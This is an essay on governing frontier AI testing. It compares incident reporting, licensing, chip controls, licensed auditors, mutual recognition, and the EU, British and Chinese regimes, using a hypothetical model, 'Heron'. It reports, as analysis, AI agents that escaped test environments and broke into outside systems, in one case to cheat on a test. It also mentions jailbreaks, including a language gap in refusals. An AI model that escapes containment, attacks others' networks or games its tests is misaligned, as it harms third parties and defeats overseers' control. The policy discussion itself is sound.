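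Incident reports could be useful sooner. Suppose that Heron, working as an agent in an internal test in California, escapes the test environment and breaks into a hospital's network in Nairobi. The hospital notices an intruder but doesn't know it is an AI model. The developer knows what Heron did but may not know whom it harmed. Under a shared system, the developer would report to its own government, which would warn Kenya's, and testers elsewhere could check whether other models behave the same way. Everyone would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, because otherwise a company's models would appear more dangerous simply because it reported more openly.

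Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that an autonomous AI agent had been involved in a cyberattack on his company in July. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Investigators would learn much more from traces than from a summary, but traces might also contain trade secrets or a working attack, so companies would probably disagree about who should receive them. An international reporting system can pass on warnings, but only a government with power over a developer can require it to file a report or repair its model.

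Countries without testers need help before they can use any of this. That means training staff, lending computing power, and letting small institutes borrow tests or send staff to larger ones. The gaps the World Internet Conference found suggest that many countries would need a lot of help. This support does not compel anyone or guarantee access to models, and without early access even an institute with excellent staff can only test models that have already been released.

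The international body is the most ambitious proposal and the least specific. Under the Call, it would convene states when a threshold is crossed, but it could not stop a training run. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired, and whose standards are not binding until national regulators adopt them. In 2025, a group of experts had asked for stronger measures: a list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent oversight body. As Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* pointed out, the experts left governments to agree on the details, which is the hard part. A body could have inspectors and binding powers only if states granted them in a treaty, and the United States has already said that it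 does not want a new global structure.

### Why involve more countries and more researchers

Everyone in this debate accepts that harm from AI crosses borders, and the Paris signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks by itself. Supporters of broad participation tend to overstate what this implies. If a strict American regulator kept a dangerous model off the market, it would protect people in Kenya too, without any Kenyan testers. But an American regulator answers to Americans. It might accept a risk that falls mainly on foreign hospitals, or keep quiet about a flaw until American companies had fixed their own systems, and it could do little about a model from China. Cross-border harm is therefore a strong reason to share warnings and to have standards that cover every developer, but a weaker reason for many countries to run the same tests.

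A better reason for having many testers is that they know different languages and uses of AI. A red team in San Francisco might find that Heron refuses to write attack code when asked in English, but never learn that it complies in Swahili. An attacker anywhere could exploit that gap with a translation program. The team may also know nothing about how people in Kenya pay by phone, and so miss a fraud that a local tester would try in the first hour.

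Developers could solve part of this problem by hiring more Swahili speakers, and a licensing authority could require them to. Local knowledge is harder to hire, especially knowledge of how a country runs its power grid or elections, which its government may be unwilling to share with a foreign company. But supporters would have a stronger case if they could show how many serious problems home-country testers miss. The International Network's joint exercises could measure this.

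Another argument for broad participation is democratic. Bengio told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all." Altman and Amodei agreed at the same meeting that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives the example of a policy that let Anthropic silently make its product's answers worse for people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make that choice.

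The complaint is fair, but joining the tests would only partly answer it, because testers learn about a model but get no vote on its release. A government with its own results can challenge the developer's instead of having to take the developer's word. But governments do not always represent the people affected. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, for example, signed the Call, and neither is a democracy.

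Konwinski also argues that "safety is error correction." In his view, medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find errors. He adds that if advanced AI could threaten humanity, more of the best researchers should be studying it, yet the universities behind many of its breakthroughs can hardly get access to the most advanced systems.

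Suppose Heron has a hidden flaw, and each team has a 20% chance of finding it. If ten teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But if all ten run the same benchmark with the same tools, they will tend to miss the same things, and the tenth team adds almost nothing. This creates some tension in the case for broad participation, because the shared methods that make results comparable also make the testers more alike. A sensible programme would have every team run a small common set of tests and then spend most of its time on whatever it thinks the others have missed.

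More testers would also make leaks more likely, as supporters of licensing point out.

Konwinski's own examples, medicine and aviation, do little to support the case against licensing, because both are heavily licensed. Pilots report mistakes and researchers publish the side effects of drugs, but an authority still decides who may fly planes or sell drugs. These industries suggest that wide scrutiny and a strict authority can work together, provided the authority does not let companies keep their evidence secret.

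Beyond scrutiny, Konwinski proposes an open research commons with frontier-scale computing, access to state-of-the-art models, and public and philanthropic money, so that scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He does not expect it to match the companies' budgets, but thinks having less money might push it towards methods they overlook. If the commons succeeded, it might become a frontier developer. A licensing authority would then have to decide whether to admit an institution whose purpose is openness, and the commons could probably not meet strict security conditions without giving up much of what makes it valuable.

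### Losing Anthropic's models in June 2026

Many European governments are most persuaded by the argument that no country should depend on another's decision about access. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Dutch members of parliament asked whether the country had become too dependent on American AI, and reminded ministers of their own aim to prevent such dependence from leaving the Netherlands open to blackmail.

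Aerdts (2026), the state secretary who replied for the government at the end of August, confirmed that Washington had not warned the Netherlands. Europe had no model at the level of Fable or Mythos, so the Dutch would try to strengthen European AI and, in the meantime, work with EU partners and other "middle powers" to secure access to what they needed. The Dutch government had already sent parliament an international AI strategy on 3 July, which warned about Europe's reliance on a small number of foreign providers and proposed coalitions with like-minded countries. In Geneva a few days later, Viola spoke of building a "sovereign AI ecosystem" in Europe. He did not mention the withdrawal, but said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of timely information-sharing.

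The same Dutch reply also gives good reasons not to panic. Aerdts expected the effects on Dutch business to be limited because the restrictions had ended, and thought that banning any one model would do little harm to competitiveness while there were enough good alternatives. Open models were getting close to the best ones, and independent research suggested that companies often did not need a frontier model to find weaknesses in their software. The government was also wary of relying on a foreign model for that work, since it would create another dependency. But Aerdts warned that a similar decision in future could have a bigger impact, and that companies without access might eventually fall behind in finding and fixing their weaknesses.

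Broader testing might not have helped. Even with the best AI safety institute in the world and a full report on Mythos, the Netherlands would have lost access to the model on the same day. To become less dependent, it would need its own model, open weights that nobody can withdraw, or an agreement that guarantees access. The first two would give more parties control of frontier models, which supporters of a small licensed group want to avoid. Building a European model would also be slow and expensive. The Dutch government says this requires computing power, capital, talent and good data, but it still wants the market to pay for the largest AI computing centres.

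The June episode does reveal a weakness in broad participation. Foreign institutes can test an American model before release only while the American government allows it. An export-control order that covers everyone outside the country can cover the testers too, so they may lose access just when a model has alarmed Washington enough to restrict it. A reliable international system would need an exemption for testers, written in advance. The September Call asks companies to give evaluators sufficient access, but its three demands do not include such an exemption.

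### Whether wide agreement means weak rules

Critics of broad participation can point out that texts dozens of governments and companies are willing to sign tend to commit them to little. The ministers in Seoul were unspecific, the Paris Call sets no shared limits, and in September the leaders asked the UN only to "explore" an institution. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, but thought the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

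Amodei's proposal to begin with narrow agreements is a good reply. Countries that disagree about almost everything may still agree that nobody should use AI to build biological weapons. They could then develop ways to check that promise and use the same methods for harder ones. The danger is that they stop after the first step. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the weapons themselves since the 1970s and still has no inspection system. A new promise about AI would add little without the verification that Amodei lists as his second area.

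I think the best reply is that testing does not need unanimity. A sound test result is useful even if half the world ignores it, whereas a pause on development fails if one important rival refuses to join. Canada, France and the other Paris signatories can publish results in a common format without waiting for the United States or China, and any government that wants stricter rules can write the shared tests into its own law. The weakness of international agreements is less of a problem if they only have to provide methods and evidence, and national governments handle enforcement.

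This reply works well for standards and incident reports but less well for stopping a dangerous release, where the important decision usually belongs to the developer or its home government. Paris was mildly encouraging because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, although the United States did not. American companies can evidently make international promises without their government, but they may be unable to keep them, because an American export-control order could stop any of the three from showing a model to a foreign tester.

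## Proposals that combine licences with international testing

Many governments want a say in frontier testing, but few can compel a frontier developer to do anything. Four proposals try to address this by having national authorities enforce shared international standards or rely on shared test results. Each gives countries a different reason to take part: access to markets, access to chips, confidence in private auditors, or less duplicated work.

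### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would check whether a country's laws included the agreed minimum standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

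Under this scheme, Heron's American developer would deal only with an American regulator. The company would need a licence for itself and another to develop and deploy Heron, and the data centre would need a third. International inspectors would examine the regulator's laws and its capacity to enforce them, but would not normally inspect Heron itself.

The model licence would apply above about 10^24 operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that international proposals generally set lower thresholds than national laws, and this one looks very low today. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 20 times that much computation, and the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) starts at 100 times the licence threshold. Many developers well behind the frontier would therefore need licences. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust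 the figure over time, partly because algorithms are becoming more efficient, but that is a reason to lower it further.

These proposals keep international inspectors away from companies mainly to protect secrets. Anyone who studied the leading developers closely enough to judge their safety would probably learn how they build their systems, and could pass that on. National regulators would act as a firewall between the companies and the international body. This only partly solves the problem, because the people writing the standards also need to understand the most advanced systems. Suppose an American company finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation. The threshold ought to fall, but the US government would not want to tell its rivals why. It could recommend a lower threshold without explaining it, but other countries would have less reason to agree.

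Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them and would only have to impose the penalties themselves. For larger countries, the main attraction is trade. Punishing a country that breaks an international agreement usually takes political will, and every government would prefer another to go first. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so every member would already have them in law. A country that lost its certificate would then lose its markets unless governments acted to prevent it.

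If a few large markets left this arrangement, others might follow, and the agreement might shrink to a weaker version or collapse. The sanction is also least credible against the United States, the country that matters most. If it lost its certificate, the other members would have to ban American AI. The Dutch government admitted this summer that Europe had nothing as good as the best American models, so members would be under great pressure to overlook the violation. The import ban would also be difficult to apply to ordinary goods, since a customs officer can't tell whether a foreign engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump.

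Trager and colleagues borrow the design from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. Ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fall short of the International Maritime Organization's standards. The share of countries complying with the international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold.

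These figures show that countries will change their rules to keep access to markets, but they are weaker evidence that the rules work. Aircraft improved over those 75 years for other reasons, and nobody can measure money laundering well. The great powers also agree more about aviation than about AI. They all want planes to land safely, but some of them might see AI monitoring as a chance to learn what a rival's companies can do.

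### Controlling chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield starts with the national system already outlined, in which companies might eventually need approval for each large training run. An International AI Agency would then write common safeguards and check whether companies and data centres followed them. Checking them directly is more intrusive than certifying countries, although Belfield thinks the two approaches lie on a spectrum.

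The agency would start by comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Later it could monitor data centres remotely by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run. The agency would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing. Last, the agency would send inspectors, but only to the largest sites, mainly to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

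A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to take part. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency found to comply with the safeguards. Belfield models this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each restricted nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Chips also go out of date so quickly that a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. A register of chip owners could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them.

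National governments would do the enforcing, through their own approvals and export controls. The agency would supply the findings.

The final part of the scheme is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would build a huge data centre and train frontier models together. If a pilot succeeded, the project could absorb the remaining private and national efforts, and chipmakers might sell their best chips only to it. That would leave a single frontier developer among the allied countries, fewer than under any of the licensing proposals. Many governments would take part, but Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. The closest comparison is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which Belfield admits is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield ranks the allied project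 above private and national ones for legitimacy and safety, but below them for feasibility.

Belfield thinks the chip agreement would probably have to start without China, which has many of the world's other frontier developers. Export controls also encourage smuggling and give countries a reason to build their own chip industries. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that allows only some countries to have the best chips. The scheme also depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computation. If developers found much more efficient methods, or learned to train well across many small data centres, chip controls would no longer determine who could build frontier models.

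It would also be slow to set up. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement, and Belfield expects that building these institutions could take years or decades. Parts of the proposal could start sooner, because export controls already exist and the national institutes already test models together.

### Licensing the auditors

Dean Ball, a former White House official, would license auditors instead of developers. In *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in June 2026, Ball proposes that a federal agency or council approve private auditors to examine frontier companies. The auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety framework and how it controls the use of AI to build better AI. Ball was about to join OpenAI at the time and is affiliated with Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of auditing.

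Ball's main argument for private auditors is that they could pay experts more than a government can, buy computing power faster and try new methods, such as continuous audits carried out partly by AI. Several could operate at once and specialise in different areas, such as cyberattacks or biology. They would audit the company as a whole, so the system would still work if models began to change every day.

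The government could make certification compulsory, or it could reward certified companies by protecting them from some lawsuits or buying only from them. Ball expects insurers and large customers to avoid uncertified companies in any case.

This design has no international body. Ball hopes other governments would accept the audits, which would spare American companies some of the checks they face in places like the European Union. Ball also thinks these governments would trust a private body more than an arm of the American government. This seems optimistic, because the auditors would depend on an American licence, and a European government that relied on them would still be exposed to American politics.

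The Great American AI Act, a draft law that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released for comment in June 2026, takes up much of this idea. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor and give it enough access to do the work. CAISI would issue the licences and could revoke one if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Developers that broke the transparency rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day. CAISI would need to grow a lot. Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) puts its current funding at $15 million and the proposed amount at $100 million a year.

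In Ball's version, auditors would only check a company against rules it had written for itself. Ball accepts this limitation but replies that nobody else can yet write better rules, and that auditors who spend years inside the companies could eventually help to set proper standards. Under the draft law, auditors would also judge from the start whether the company's framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a company could not pass by faithfully following a weak plan. The quality of the audit would depend heavily on how officials define "acceptable", and the draft would let the Secretary of Commerce update key definitions.

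Letting developers choose their auditors is also risky, because strict auditors might lose business to lenient ones. CAISI's power to revoke licences is the main protection against this. The draft also makes auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited. That would make it easier to find willing auditors, but it removes one reason to audit carefully. An auditor who found a violation could only refer it to federal or state attorneys general, who could ask a court for an injunction, and Heron might be on sale by then.

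The draft's international provisions do little to make the auditors look neutral. American agencies would form coalitions with like-minded governments and promote American standards abroad. China could not join unless the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with World Trade Organization rules.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, grew out of this draft and keeps the licensed auditors. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* reports that it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could respond to a bad audit faster than through a lawsuit. OpenAI supported the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any strict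 requirements on companies. By the end of September, efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled in Congress, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

### Government tests that other countries accept

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes compulsory government testing of models that define the frontier before they are released. Companies would still test their own models, with more outside scrutiny as the risks grew. Legislation would back the government tests by giving governments a range of powers in advance, from demanding more information or stronger safeguards to restricting a developer's access to computing power. Developers would not need a licence to develop a model.

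Each government would enforce its own law. To avoid repeating one another's work, governments would agree on test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and hold joint testing exercises. They could then recognise each other's assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent".

Two of the twelve people who wrote the 2023 certification proposal worked at Microsoft, but the company's new framework puts much less pressure on countries to join. The framework's summary includes no trade penalty for staying out. Countries would join to get good evidence without producing all of it, and perhaps to get new models to their businesses sooner. Microsoft would also benefit because it sells AI in many countries.

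Mutual recognition depends largely on what counts as equivalent. No two testing regimes are identical, so a government that wanted to keep its own full review could always point to a difference. Countries without testers would have little to offer in return, and recognition might in practice mean that they accepted American or British results.

Microsoft wants governments to do these tests partly because they have sensitive data, presumably including classified knowledge about weapons, but tests that rely on such data are among the hardest to share. Kenya or Japan might receive a result from Washington without the questions, the answers or the reasons for the score. The unexplained threshold in the certification scheme poses the same difficulty, and neither proposal fully resolves it.

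### One model and five reviews

Suppose Heron's developer wants to sell it in five jurisdictions, and each requires a 30-day review by one team. These figures are illustrative.

If the reviews happen one after another, the last market opens after 150 days. That delay is a serious problem for a frontier developer, which, as Ball points out, earns back much of the cost of training in the first few months after release. Fixing Heron also becomes awkward, because if the third team finds a jailbreak and the developer retrains the model, the first two teams will have approved an outdated version. Repeating both reviews would bring the total to 210 days.

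If all five teams work at the same time, every market can open after 30 days, and a fix reaches everyone at once. But this requires five capable teams, and few countries have even one. The developer also has to give all five secure access and answer five sets of questions, many of them the same. Belfield expects companies to press for common methods as a result.

Under mutual recognition, one team does the main 30-day review. The other four accept its results and each spend five days on local matters, such as whether Heron refuses dangerous requests in their languages. If all four start when the main review ends, the last market opens after 35 days.

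| Arrangement | Days until the last market opens | Total work, in team-days | Chance of finding a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reviews in sequence | 150 | 150 | 67% |
| Five reviews in parallel | 30 | 150 | 67% |
| One main review, then four local tests | 35 | 50 | 20%, plus whatever the local tests add |

The last column is based on the earlier assumption that each full review has an independent 20% chance of finding the flaw, so five reviews together have about a 67% chance.

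Mutual recognition is therefore much faster than reviews in sequence, but no faster than reviews in parallel. It takes 100 fewer team-days than parallel reviews, but provides less scrutiny. Governments could use some of the saved time for other work. Belfield suggests that the national institutes might specialise, so one team could test Heron's knowledge of biology while another tested its hacking ability, and each could rely on the other's results. Like mutual recognition, this would require the institutes to trust each other.

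The four other authorities would have to believe that the lead team tried hard to draw out Heron's abilities, that it tested the version the developer will sell, and that it would report bad news about a company that might be important to its country's economy. They would also need to agree on who leads. If the developer could choose, it would have reason to pick the most lenient reviewer. If the developer's home country always led, American testers would review most of the leading models, and the other four jurisdictions would be relying on the US government again.

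Trager and colleagues describe how aviation regulators have managed a similar problem. Countries can recognise each other's licences because there is a common minimum standard, a way to check that it is met and a right to stop flights. China accepts a foreign flight crew's licences if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The American aviation authority checks for itself whether other countries meet those standards, and can bar the airlines of a country that does not. Governments can also act alone in an emergency, as Britain did in 2015 when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed.

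Frontier AI lacks a common minimum. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. If the lead team's verdict on Heron can't reliably guarantee safety, four other governments should not treat it as a guarantee.

The authorities could more reasonably accept the lead team's measurements. The lead team might report that Heron broke into seven of ten test networks, and list the tools it had and the number of attempts it made. Each authority would decide for itself whether that result was acceptable. The authorities would have to trust the lead team's competence and honesty, but not its judgement of how much risk to take, and a cautious government could still keep Heron out of its market. They could also repeat a few randomly chosen tests, to give the lead team a reason to be careful. If each of the four spent two extra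 days on this, the total would rise from 50 team-days to 58.

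## How the European Union, Britain and Asian governments organise testing

Before a government relies on another country's measurements of Heron, it needs to know whether the lead team had a right to access the model or only an invitation, and whether the team ran its own tests or read the developer's. The European Union has strong legal powers but few testers. Britain's testers are good, but it has no legal power to demand a model. China makes companies pass an assessment before they launch a chatbot, but most of the assessment concerns political and other unlawful content.

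### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold that Anthropic proposed for the United States in June. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users. This could include a small but capable model like o1-mini, but only after someone had noticed its capabilities.

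All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks linked to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Article 55 of the AI Act also requires these providers to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, attack it to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

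The developer does this testing itself and doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. Heron's developer could therefore start selling Heron in Europe as soon as it finished its evaluation and paperwork.

The Act describes these duties in general terms. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risks, then a report on each model, and sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, whom they choose themselves, unless the model is no riskier than one they have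 already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often, because few evaluators have the skills and computing power to test a frontier model.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese company is on the list. Many of the other signatories are small European firms that train no models near the frontier, and the Commission expects the safety chapter to matter to only a few providers. TechInformed reported that Meta refused to sign any of the code and complained that it was too restrictive.

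Companies that stay out must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they comply, which takes more work and gives them less legal certainty. This burden matters much more to Meta, which has offices, staff and revenue in Europe, than to a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights and earns nothing there. The Act requires such a laboratory to appoint a representative in the EU if its model poses systemic risk, but the Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no European business.

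The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. If the AI Office had doubts about Heron, it would normally start by asking the developer for documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these requests as the foundation of the system, because the office cannot judge a company's compliance without reliable facts about its models. If the answers were inadequate, or if the Act's scientific panel issued a formal alert about a systemic risk, the office could evaluate Heron itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

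The quality of that evaluation would depend on the access the testers got. Under the regulation on EUR-Lex, the Commission can ask for access through the developer's ordinary programming interface or through other technical means, including source code. Under a draft of the detailed rules, access could also include the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Through the interface alone, testers can try to trick Heron into helping with an attack, but they may never learn how much it could do with its safeguards removed. They could find that out by retraining it if they had the weights.

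If the evaluation went badly, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict Heron's sale in Europe or order the company to withdraw it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access, which makes evaluations compulsory in practice.

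This is closer to the veto Anthropic proposed in June than to a licence. Heron would probably be on sale while the Commission investigated, and the Commission would have to justify taking it off the market. Withdrawing an open-weight model after its release would nearly always be too late.

The Commission is also short of people. The unit responsible for these evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They can call on outside experts, and the scientific panel, which has been meeting with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, can advise them on what to examine. But 36 people cannot examine every new version of every frontier model in depth, so they will mostly be reading what developers send them.

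### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its powers on the two best-known developers less than three months after gaining them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to Gao Ya (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

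In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

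The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

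I find the Commission's position easier to defend as policy than as law. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers does the same damage whether or not it is on sale yet, so it would be odd if a company's duty to manage the risk began only at launch. But the exemption is fairly clear. The Commission would have a stronger case with any model already on sale when the incident happened, because the developer then had duties under Article 55 for that model. It could also point out that signatories of the code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

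If the lawyers are right, the EU has no power over a model until the company decides to sell it, and the worst known incidents took place before that stage. A company could train a model far more dangerous than Heron and use it for its own research for a year, and the Commission would have no say. Amodei's November principles, by contrast, would cover training and internal use.

National governments have a smaller role because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. This limits the effect of their delays in preparing to enforce the rest of the Act. By March, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for that work.

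Germany now plans its own institute. It would have no power under the AI Act to demand access to Heron, but it could test any model that a developer offered. Its staff might also qualify as the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint. With only 36 people in Brussels, that could be the more useful job. If the institute relied instead on private agreements with American developers, it would be copying Britain's arrangement even though the EU already has legal powers that Britain lacks.

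### Britain

No British law requires a frontier developer to submit a model for testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models that companies agree to share, before and after release. It had tested more than 30 by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and with bringing very good technical staff into government on lower salaries than companies pay.

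Companies that cooperate get free testing from a capable team with access to the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and sharing their models makes them look responsible. But the companies or their own government can end the cooperation at any time. Britain lost its early access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn, after the White House asked companies to hold them back.

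In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government had introduced no such law by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, but mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, and they had not used that power.

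An MP asked in January what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI found that it might seriously help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use and referred to the powers in sectoral laws, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That approach works for a medical chatbot, which has a medical regulator, but much less well for a model that could help design a pathogen, because someone using it at home is not in any regulated sector.

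In June a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, some of which could extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release regardless. The government's reply, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, confirmed that AISI had tested both models beforehand. Good red teams find jailbreaks in almost every model, so this does not prove that Anthropic was wrong to go ahead. That depends largely on how difficult each jailbreak is and whether the developer fixed it. But if AISI had thought the release was reckless, it could have said so but had no power to stop it.

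The fullest official criticism came in November from a cross-party committee of MPs. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI's work but stresses that AISI is not a regulator. The committee believes voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anybody will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Three of the ten gaps it lists in Britain's framework directly concern testing.

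AISI has no statutory right to access a model. No independent body has to check developers' safety claims, so the public often has to rely on the developer's word. The government also lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. Other gaps on the list include weak controls on training and on the internal use of unreleased models, no obligation to report incidents, and insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open weights. If Parliament filled all ten gaps, British law would go further than the AI Act. A power to halt deployment, combined with controls on training, would also bring Britain fairly close to a licensing regime.

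The committee wants the government to explain how old and new laws would fit together. It suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It is also collecting evidence on how Britain could secure such a convention in 2027, when the country leads the G20.

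A right of access would be less useful than it sounds because, as the committee admits, most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could respond by launching there a few months late, and much of the harm would fall on British businesses. A legal right could also weaken the present relationship between AISI and companies, which currently give its staff informal help that would be hard to define in a statute. A company facing a legal demand might hand over only what the law required and have its lawyers check anything else.

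I still think the committee is right about access. AISI's cooperation with companies is most likely to break down over a model that a company badly wants to release. Parliament could let AISI use the power only after a company had refused access. The European Commission's powers work similarly, since it asks for information first and can hold a structured dialogue before it demands access to a model.

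The government has not committed itself. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### China

China comes closest to requiring permission before release, although its rules were not designed for frontier risks. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot. The requirement applies to public services and has no compute threshold, so a small company with a modest chatbot has to file, while a laboratory that keeps a huge model for research does not.

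The company tests its own service or pays a third party to do it. It sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which can try out the service itself before passing the application to Beijing. The process works much like pre-release approval, although its Chinese name means "filing" or "putting on record". A company cannot legally launch its service until it has completed the process, and officials can send an application back with demands for changes.

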